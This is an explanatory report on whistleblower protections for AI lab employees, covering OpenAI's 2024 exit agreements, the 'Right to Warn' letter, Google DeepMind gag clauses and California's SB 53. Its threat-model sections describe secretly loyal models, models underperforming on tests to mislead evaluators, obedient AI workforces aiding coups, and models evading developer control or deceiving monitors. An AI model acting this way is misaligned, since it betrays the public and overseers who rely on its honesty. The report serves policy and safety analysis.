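# Whistleblower protections for AI lab employees as a check on secret schemes by insiders

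## What is an insider scheme at an AI lab, and why might employees expose it?

An insider scheme at an AI lab is a secret plan by people inside the company to use its AI for their own wealth or power, against the company's rules, the law or the public interest. An engineer might trade shares based on forecasts from a model that nobody outside the company can use. On a larger scale, a chief executive might have future models trained to obey one person. Whistleblower protections are laws that forbid employers from punishing workers for reporting wrongdoing. They matter because the people best placed to notice a scheme work alongside those running it and can lose their jobs for reporting it.

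The labs here are frontier developers, companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in California's AI law SB 53. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known.

### Models that stay inside the company

A frontier developer uses a new model itself before anyone else can. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls this internal deployment, meaning only the organisation that built the system can use it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that this period usually lasts weeks or months. Their example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

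AI labs do not release every model they build. In August 2026, Anthropic described an exploratory "Model 2" that it was using heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and had no plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Three months later, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that people at the companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. One person with access to an unreleased model can already do a great deal that others cannot. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

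*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes external oversight of companies' internal use of their models as limited. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access to evaluate the company's safety, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot programme appears much more restrictive. Companies do monitor their own models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage, with close monitoring of model behaviour. It is less clear whether monitoring designed to catch a misbehaving model would also catch a senior person giving improper orders to an obedient one.

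### Three risk factors

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what people with such access might do in the extreme case, where a small group, or even one person, uses AI to seize control of a state. The report, from Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, names three things that would make this easier.

One is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. In 2025 many employees could still use their company's strongest models, including "helpful-only" versions with few safety guardrails. Forethought expects companies to tighten that access as models become more dangerous, but doubts that the restrictions would bind company leaders. A chief executive could demand unmonitored use on grounds of productivity or legal liability, and could steer computing power towards favoured projects. There is good reason to keep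 a dangerous model away from criminals and foreign governments, but restricting access can also leave it in the hands of very few people. Forethought recommends sharing dangerous capabilities with several trusted parties, such as auditors, board members and a large number of employees, and never with just one.

Another is secret loyalty, a hidden disposition trained into a model to serve a particular person or group. Such a model would appear to work for the company or its customers while advancing someone else's interests. If the lab used it to help build the next generation of models, it could pass the loyalty on to them. It could also deliberately underperform on tests so that outsiders would underestimate its capabilities. In April 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to instill a secret loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing, because the training took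 a large amount of technical work. If AI research were automated, people would do much less of that work, so fewer employees would be in a position to notice.

A scheme could also involve an AI workforce loyal to its leaders, and that loyalty need not be secret. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained that people who try to centralise power have to rely on many others, who slow them down because they have their own ethical standards and want a plausible justification for what they are doing. AI systems that simply follow instructions would remove this constraint and leave fewer human witnesses.

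These factors reinforce one another. An executive with obedient AI staff could order them to insert secret loyalties, and if only the executive had access to the best research models, auditors would struggle to find what those models had hidden.

Forethought itself says that all of this depends on AI much more capable than what existed in April 2025. The models Mills describes are closer to that level, but they do not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field. A scheme to make money requires much less capable AI than a coup does. A model that is unusually good at finding software flaws or predicting prices might be enough, if insiders had it a few months before anyone else had its equal.

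### A scheme and the traces it leaves

Suppose an executive at a frontier developer obtains a copy of a new internal model without the usual monitoring, saying it is for strategic planning. The executive books computing power for it under a dull project name and has it trade through a friend's investment fund. When that goes well, the executive asks two trusted engineers to secretly add examples to the next model's training data so that it will subtly favour the executive's interests.

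Staff who allocate chips would see a project using capacity with no research group attached and no results. Security staff would see the unusual permission or a gap in the usage logs. Forethought recommends that labs take a digital fingerprint of each model straight after training and store it in several places; if they did, the security team could learn from a later mismatch that someone had altered the model. An engineer who prepares training data might find a batch of examples that no team recognises, and a code reviewer might find a change to the training program with no stated purpose. Inserting a secret loyalty may require quite specific techniques, which are much easier to detect for someone who can read the full code and data. An accountant might notice computing costs that match no product, or a payment to the fund.

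Each of these people has seen one odd thing rather than the scheme itself, and each odd thing has an ordinary explanation, because labs run confidential projects, executives get exceptions and logs fail. This puts them in a worse position than most famous whistleblowers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 well-known cases between 1978 and 2020, in which at least 90% of the whistleblowers knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. The sample includes only people who reported, so it cannot show how many others knew of only part of some wrongdoing and kept quiet.

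Past whistleblowing cases give some reason to expect that AI lab employees would come forward. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they exposed, and at least 87% appeared to act at least partly from moral motives, although most cases offered no financial reward anyway. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) adds that often only the people who helped create a particular model can recognise its risks. It also says that fear of retaliation keeps employees from coming forward.

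### What whistleblower law does

Retaliation means punishing an employee for a report, for example by dismissal, demotion or loss of pay. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation. Whether a report qualifies depends on what it says, who makes it and who receives it, so an employee who truthfully reports a real danger can still be unprotected if the report falls short on any one of these requirements.

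The basic protection for whistleblowers is a ban on retaliation. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that an employee whose company breaks the ban can usually sue or complain to a government agency, and may win money or get their old job back. But these remedies come only after the employee has been harmed, so someone deciding whether to report a suspicion about the chief executive has to weigh the chance of winning a case later against the risk of being out of work in the meantime.

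Contracts are the next obstacle. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids sharing confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even with public information. Employers can add pressure to either one by threatening to take away a departing worker's vested equity, the shares or share-like units the worker has already earned. American law generally lets competent adults sign away their rights. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but few people want to take that risk. Some whistleblower statutes therefore declare such promises void in advance. LawAI regards this as essential because a company could otherwise use a broadly worded agreement to defeat the statute's other protections.

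Whistleblower laws also specify who may receive a report, which may be a government agency or a manager inside the company but is much less often a journalist. The distinction matters especially for trade secrets, which nearly any useful evidence at an AI lab could contain. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Under that rule, the security engineer in the example could give the access logs to a prosecutor but not to a newspaper.

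Most statutes offer whistleblowers no reward, but a few programmes pay them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, and its counterpart for commodity trading give whistleblowers 10–30% of the sanction that results from their tip, according to Beri and Baker.

### Employment at will, and a patchwork of exceptions

All of these rules are exceptions to a default that favours the employer. Under employment at will, a company can dismiss a worker at any time, without notice and for no reason, unless a contract provides otherwise. The worker can quit on the same terms. Every US state except Montana follows this doctrine (Ali, 2026, *Filling in the Gap*).

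Courts have softened the doctrine with the public policy exception, which lets a worker sue over a dismissal that violates a clear public policy of the state. Its reach varies widely. Many judges want a statute or constitutional provision that forbids the specific conduct the worker complained of, and some states do not recognise the exception. Ali describes the case of Catherine Coward, a psychiatric nurse in Georgia. After a patient attempted suicide, she told her supervisor that severe understaffing had made the attempt possible, and the hospital fired her. Her claim under Georgia's whistleblower statute failed because no state law made understaffing a crime, and Georgia has no public policy exception.

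Federal law does not fill the gap. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts more than 50 federal statutes with whistleblower protections, but most of them cover a particular subject. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that handles many of the complaints, enforces more than 20 of these laws. OSHA's list includes airlines, nuclear power, pipelines, railroads, securities, tax, antitrust and money laundering, but not AI. Each law also sets its own deadline for complaints, according to OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart*. Government employees have broader protection, but this is of little use here because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out, private companies build most foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products run.

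A lab employee's protection therefore depends heavily on the state, which for most is California. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code protects public and private workers who report a violation of any law or regulation, either to a government agency or inside the company. LawAI rates it the most important existing protection for people at frontier AI companies. But the worker must have reasonable cause to believe that someone broke a law or rule, the same limit that defeated Coward. In the example, the accountant who finds the payment to the fund can probably point to a violation. The engineer who finds the strange training data may not be able to, since inserting a secret loyalty may not be illegal in itself, as Forethought observes. New York's broader statute also covers a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".

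Lawmakers have begun to write AI-specific rules. SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, expressly protects certain AI whistleblowers, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* reports. The federal bills assessed in Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* are still proposals.

### When the schemers run the company

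An internal complaints procedure relies on the company wanting to know about a scheme. That is a reasonable assumption if the schemer is a mid-level engineer, and the head of security can then cut off the engineer's access the same afternoon, faster than any regulator could act. But Forethought worries most about schemes by senior executives, and for those the assumption is poor. An executive who hears of an internal report learns who noticed the scheme and what they saw, and may have the authority to close the project, change the logging rules or move the employee to other work.

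The law sometimes puts employees in this position. According to Ali, many state statutes require a worker to tell a supervisor first, so that the company can fix the problem before the government gets involved, while others require a report to the government first. A worker who reports to the wrong one first can lose all protection.

Todd Jarrell's case, also in Ali, involved nobody as senior as a chief executive. Jarrell, a cable technician in West Virginia, found that coworkers were sabotaging the company's own lines to earn overtime repairing them. A supervisor told him the saboteurs were "untouchable" and had "friends in high places". Jarrell went over the supervisor's head to upper management, and the company still fired him within a year. He sued under the public policy exception. A state statute made the sabotage a crime, and Jarrell alleged that someone had died because the lines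 were down in a medical emergency. The state's highest court sided with the company in 2023 because it read the statute as protecting property, not the public.

Half of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied first reported within their organisation, but by their last report more than 80% had gone outside it. An employee who suspects a lab's leaders has reason to skip internal reporting if the law protects people who go straight outside.

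## How did OpenAI's exit agreements keep former employees quiet, and what changed in 2024?

Unlike current employees, former employees can report a scheme without risking dismissal, but OpenAI had another way to keep them quiet. For years it asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. From 2019 it also warned them that they could lose their vested equity if they refused. After journalists published the documents in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the threat and released most signatories from their promises. Former employees were still bound by ordinary confidentiality obligations, which cover most of the facts that would reveal an insider scheme.

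### What a departing employee signed

In 2024 OpenAI was a private company worth about $80 billion, and its employees often expected to earn more from equity than from salary. They could not sell that equity on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company arranges. OpenAI controlled both whether employees kept their equity and whether they could sell it.

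The fullest account of what happened when someone resigned comes from hundreds of pages of leaked documents that Vox reported on 22 May 2024. The employee received termination documents, including a general release, in which the signer gives up legal claims against the company. The accompanying letter gave employees 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their vested units. But in two cases the documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer and get advice on a promise that lasts for life. One employee asked for another week to review them, and a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and got a warning that not signing could affect their equity.

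The signer agreed not to make disparaging statements about OpenAI to "any third party" in a way reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. Read literally, "any third party" includes a government agency, and in July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. The signer also agreed to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) reports that even acknowledging the agreement existed would violate it. Anyone who broke these promises became liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong that quotes the clauses, points out that a former employee who wrote a critical blog post could in principle owe more than they owned.

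Some signers read the clause more narrowly. Beth Barnes, who signed when she left OpenAI and went on to lead research at the evaluation group METR, commented under the post that she had assumed the clause could not cover true and reasonable statements. Lawyers later told her the whole agreement was unlikely to hold up in court.

An American contract normally requires each side to give something, which lawyers call consideration, and a company that wants a departing employee's silence usually offers extra severance pay in return. OpenAI instead offered people the equity they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

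When one former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI sent new papers. It dropped the threat to cancel his units but warned that he would be ineligible for future tender offers, so he would still own the equity but might have no way to sell it. The incorporation documents of the holding company that managed the equity gave OpenAI discretion over who could take part in these sales and allowed it to reduce any dismissed employee's vested equity to zero.

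That power to take dismissed workers' equity may matter more for insider schemes than the exit agreement does, because it hung over people who still worked there. The terms would have let an executive fire a curious security engineer and take the engineer's equity. OpenAI says it has never taken anyone's vested equity, but an employee deciding whether to report something could not have counted on that.

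Because the secrecy clause barred signers from disclosing the agreement, outsiders could easily take their silence as a sign that they had no serious complaints. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, including some who were by then working on safety evaluations and AI policy elsewhere. Many current employees did not know about the agreement either, so they could not consider it when they joined or plan for it before they resigned.

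### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher whose job included forecasting AI progress. In 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". By his account, Altman agreed but not much changed. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He refused to sign the exit papers.

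Kokotajlo was prepared to give up his vested OpenAI equity because, he said, he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he would say. He told the New York Times that the equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, and wrote on LessWrong that it made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

OpenAI later told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo therefore seems not to have lost the money, but he expected to lose it when he decided not to sign. Most people in his position signed.

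### The disclosures of May 2024

In mid-May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's team for controlling very advanced AI, both left. Leike's first public explanation was only "I resigned." Piper's article on 17 May described OpenAI's exit agreement publicly for the first time and gave it as a reason why former employees said so little. Afterwards, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources close to the company understood this to be a change of policy. When asked whether it was, the spokesperson said only that the statement "reflects reality".

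Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but that OpenAI had never used it. He said he had not known about the provision and should have, and called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

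The documents that Vox published on 22 May made these accounts harder to believe. Kwon and Diane Yoon, OpenAI's vice-president of people, had signed the letter with the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents on 10 April 2023.

Gizmodo took Altman's signatures to suggest that he did know. He approved the documents by signing them, but chief executives sign long legal papers without reading every clause, so he may not have known. Kwon's position is harder to explain, because the letter he signed stated the condition plainly. When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the incorporation documents without Altman knowing, Kwon apologized but did not address the question.

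Altman and other executives took questions from staff about the contract the same day, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported. OpenAI then announced that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from the old ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual provision, the company also promises not to disparage the employee.

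The company did all this under pressure from the press and its own staff, without an order from any court or regulator. Tech Policy Press notes that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection and that OpenAI backed down because of the media coverage. That coverage depended on people willing to leak documents they had promised to keep secret.

### How far the release went

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes the message OpenAI sent to former staff on 23 May, which promised not to cancel their vested units. OpenAI told some recipients that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", but released others only from particular clauses. Barnes was unsure of the legal status of the email that released her, because the original agreement required both sides to sign any change.

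OpenAI's email to one person who had worked there in 2017 waived the non-disparagement clause but not the duty to keep the agreement secret. Announcing the release would therefore have broken the contract. The former employee wrote to the company for permission to mention the release, and the company granted it.

That may partly explain why, around the start of June, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* found only five people who had publicly reported their release. In reply to doubts about how many others had been released, Piper was confident that OpenAI had retracted the agreement widely and that most recipients had not commented publicly. Piper knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, except people with mutual agreements. People who had signed earlier did not always receive the email, but could get a release by asking.

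Piper's exceptions included Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom used to work at OpenAI. These exceptions are few, but senior people are the most likely to have seen how a company's top executives behave.

OpenAI took longer to settle its policy on share sales. In May 2024 a spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they now worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. In June, CNBC reported that OpenAI would let current and former employees take part in tender offers on equal terms.

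### "A Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Six people signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

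The signatories argued that employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account while governments do not oversee them effectively. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be causing the problem. Whistleblower law did not help enough, in their view, because it concentrates on illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

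1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by holding back vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise those concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, and let current and former employees take their concerns to the public as well as to those bodies, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
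4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already accepted much of the first principle. The fourth goes much further because it would let employees reveal confidential information. The signatories limited it by agreeing that employees should first use an adequate anonymous channel once one exists. They argued that employees should remain free to go to the public until then.

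In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders uses "trade secret" to mean information about how AI systems work that would help another organisation copy them. Confidential information is much broader and covers any non-public fact about the company, including what is said in internal discussions. In the example of the executive who trades through a friend's fund, the payment to the fund and the gap in the usage logs would be confidential, but they would hardly help a competitor build a model. The third principle could therefore protect an employee who spoke about them. The secretly added training data is a harder case, because describing it might reveal how the company trains its models.

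The principles also apply only to "risk-related" concerns, which Saunders defines as arguments that a system is causing harm or could cause it. A concern about a model with a secret loyalty easily fits that definition, but one about an executive getting rich from a well-behaved model fits less well, because the harm comes from the person using the model.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held responded that the company agreed rigorous debate was needed and already had ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. Like other internal channels, a hotline does little to help an employee who suspects the company's leaders.

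### The facts stayed confidential

Even Kokotajlo, who refused every new obligation when he left OpenAI, was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined. His refusal left him free to say that he had lost confidence in the company, but not to disclose the internal facts behind that judgment.

Barnes thought confidentiality was the larger obstacle. In her experience, confidentiality agreements already prohibit any criticism based on what someone saw inside a lab, so a non-disparagement clause matters only when the criticism rests on public information. She did not recall the possible financial penalties ever affecting her decisions. She gave more weight to confidentiality, to the informal ways labs can make life harder for critics or their colleagues, and to researchers' wish to remain neutral experts. Barnes is one person, and she had sold her equity the year before,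 so others may well have felt the threat more strongly. Still, her account suggests that removing the threat to equity helped potential whistleblowers less than one would expect from the uproar over it.

The public debate over the open letter partly supports her point. Sherwood News said that anyone hoping for startling allegations would be disappointed. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the New York Times story was that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without the required safety approval, which Microsoft denied at the time. Sherwood News suggested that the signatories' agreements might explain why the charges seemed so thin. The signatories might also have had little more to tell, and outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

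The 2024 reforms left in place the confidentiality obligations that could keep a former employee from exposing an insider scheme. A former OpenAI employee can now say that they no longer trust the chief executive, but that opinion would not give an investigator much to work with. More useful details would still be confidential, for example that a project used thousands of chips, had no research group and kept no logs. Statutes such as the Defend Trade Secrets Act override these obligations in some cases, but OpenAI's new exit papers did not widen those exceptions.

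Labs have good reasons for confidentiality. Departing staff who published a lab's training methods or security arrangements would help its competitors and anyone trying to steal its models. The open letter allows for this in its provisions on trade secrets.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms too. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on LessWrong that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said that Anthropic had been removing the terms since June, that anyone who had signed them was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Anthropic put a similar commitment into the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how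 it manages severe risks. Because these promises cover safety concerns, a former employee who accused an executive of secret trading might have to argue that the trading was one.

IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that two Google DeepMind researchers resigned in October 2026 over the company's military work. One of them, Sofia Liguori, spoke publicly even though her contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. She told Breese (2026), in *‘Nice face of the devil’*, that she had always been ready to lose her job over her activism, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different".

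Her British colleagues then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. Many had signed them as a condition of getting the job, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). These researchers had made their promise before they had seen anything they might want to criticise, whereas OpenAI had sought its promise from departing employees, who already had some idea of what that might be.

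Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion, and some asked Google to remove the restriction so they could talk publicly about the risks of AI. The Washington Post reported the dispute on 3 November. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), an executive told staff that the company does not apply the clause to former employees, and a spokesperson said that new contracts no longer extend the ban past employment. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* (2026) quotes the spokesperson as saying that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility".

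Google left existing contracts as they were, and the employees want it to change those too. "If it’s not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people," one employee told the Post. British law protects some disclosures in the public interest, even after a worker has left, but not all public criticism.

A statement that the company will not enforce a clause protects former employees less than removing it would, since a later executive could decide to enforce it. In an insider scheme, the person deciding whether to sue a former employee might be the one that employee accused. Google's concession is also limited to criticism by people who have left. According to Radar Digital, the new contracts appear to keep the ban for current employees, who are the most likely to notice a scheme while it is under way.

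## What does California's SB 53 protect?

SB 53 protects any employee of a frontier developer who reports that the company has broken the act's transparency rules. It also protects employees whose jobs concern the risk of serious AI incidents when they report a danger that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, even if no law has been broken. Few money-making schemes would reach that threshold, so an employee reporting one under SB 53 would usually need reason to believe that it broke one of the company's own published safety rules.

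Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its full text. The act requires developers to publish safety documents and report incidents to the state, and it forbids them to punish or silence employees who report problems. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the means to check their claims. Much of what the companies must do happens out of public view, so those checks depend partly on employees.

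### Which employees have protection

SB 53 added section 1107.1 to California's Labor Code. It protects "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The act lists four kinds of incident but does not specify how much responsibility qualifies an employee for protection.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes widely differing readings of the phrase. The broad reading covers anyone who works on information security, because one kind of incident is unauthorised access to a model that leads to loss of property. A narrow reading covers only the safety team, or only those members who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may eventually settle the question, but until then employees have to guess which reading applies.

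Everyone else relies on section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law. SB 53 expressly preserves other employees' right to use it to report breaches of the act.

| | Section 1107.1 (new in SB 53) | Section 1102.5 (general law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Covered employees of a frontier developer | Any employee |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | A violation of any law or regulation, including SB 53 |
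| Who may receive the report | The Attorney General; a federal authority; a person with authority over the employee; another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem | Any government or law enforcement agency; a public body holding an inquiry; a person with authority over the employee; another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation |
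| What they must believe | They have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows such a danger or breach | They have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation |

Some criticism of the act overlooks section 1102.5 (right-hand column), which also protects junior staff who report lawbreaking. In December 2025 the San Francisco Public Press reported that the act's final wording excluded thousands of low- and mid-level staff. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, likewise reads the act as almost an admission that many AI employees are not covered. Both are right about reports of dangers that break no law. But section 1102.5 would protect a junior accountant who reports that the company has lied about following its safety framework.

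Neither section protects contractors, whom AI companies often hire for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The Institute for Law & AI thinks that contractors who work full time for one company on long contracts could try to persuade a court that they are really employees. Outside evaluation organisations are in a weaker position still. According to Ganz and Koch in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, a lab can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop them from taking a concern to its board or a regulator, even when many lives are at imminent risk.

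The Labor Code also covers only people whose employment contracts fall under California law, so staff in a lab's London or New York office need other protection. SB 53 does not mention former employees, the people OpenAI's exit agreements kept quiet.

### Where a report can go

A covered employee can report to the Attorney General without telling a manager first, which helps anyone who suspects their managers. Journalists are not on either list of recipients. The Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives companies' incident reports, is not on the list in section 1107.1. An employee who reports a breach of the law to that office can rely on section 1102.5, but one who reports a danger that breaks no law may have no protection.

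Luskin finds it unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority", and whether "Attorney General" means California's or the U.S. Attorney General. The second question is easier to resolve because the act requires the Attorney General to report each year to the state legislature on what covered employees have disclosed, which makes sense only for California's.

Covered employees may also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, the hotline takes calls about violations of state or federal law and about companies that breach their fiduciary responsibility to shareholders, investors or employees. Staff must keep the caller's identity and employer confidential during the initial review. They then refer the call to the appropriate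 authority.

Section 1107.1, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), also bars a frontier developer from making or enforcing any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making one of these reports. Nor may the developer enter into a contract that stops a covered employee from using section 1102.5. If these rules had existed in 2023, they would have stopped OpenAI from using a non-disparagement clause to keep a covered employee from telling the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk, but they would not have freed that employee to tell a newspaper.

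### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The act calls a risk catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material, and if the way a frontier developer builds, stores, uses or deploys a model would contribute materially to either of two outcomes. One is that over 50 people die or suffer serious injuries. The other is property damage or losses above $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

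1. It provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition includes storage and use, so it applies to models that never leave the company. But the second item largely leaves out even large crimes if a person directs the model to commit them, and a person normally directs an insider scheme.

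The act excludes several kinds of harm. One is harm from information that a model provides if people could already find it in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. The act also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute, and lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin objects that lawful government activity can still be dangerous, citing atomic bomb tests in Nevada. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, so a secrecy term in a defence contract might override an employee's right to report. It also does not apply where federal law preempts it.

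Finally, a fall in the value of equity does not count as damage to or loss of property, so it does not count towards the $1 billion threshold. If a model's actions reduced the stock market's value by $5 billion and did no other damage, the loss would not make them a catastrophic risk. The San Francisco Public Press misreads the clause to mean that a whistleblower cannot sue over a drop in the company's share price.

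The San Francisco Public Press concluded that the act generally protects whistleblowers only after harm has occurred, but Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, said he thought it worked "before or after". The text supports Wiener, since it defines a catastrophic risk as something that may happen. The newspaper seems to have relied on the definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires actual harm. But that definition determines who is a covered employee and what companies must report, not what a covered employee may disclose.

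The threshold is a more serious problem. Under the act's wording, a danger that would kill 49 people does not qualify, and neither does one that would kill hundreds in separate incidents. Under New York's whistleblower law, by comparison, a significant danger to a single person can be enough. California's act requires only that the employee have reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, so Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported an early draft, overstated the burden when she said that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove that a safety problem would cause so much damage. Still, the Institute for Law & AI expects the threshold to discourage people, since nobody can easily estimate how many deaths a new kind of AI failure might cause.

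### What counts as a critical safety incident

For the purpose of deciding who is a covered employee, the Labor Code lists these incidents:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, modifies them or takes them out of the company, and this results in death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property. (Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine what a model does.)
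2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The act's reporting requirements for companies use almost the same list but omit property damage from the first item. If an executive secretly copied a model's weights and used them to steal $50 million, the company would have to report the access to the state only if someone died or was injured. The security staff responsible for preventing such thefts could still be covered employees.

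A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. An employee who reasonably believes the company has missed either deadline can report the failure as a breach of the law.

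### Rules for models used inside the company

The act's public disclosure rules do little to expose a model that a lab keeps to itself. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, but "deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so no transparency report is due while the model remains inside the company.

Large frontier developers have other duties that do cover internal use. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a frontier AI framework must address, three of which bear directly on insider schemes. The company must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. It must explain how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". It must also describe the internal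 governance practices that ensure people follow these procedures.

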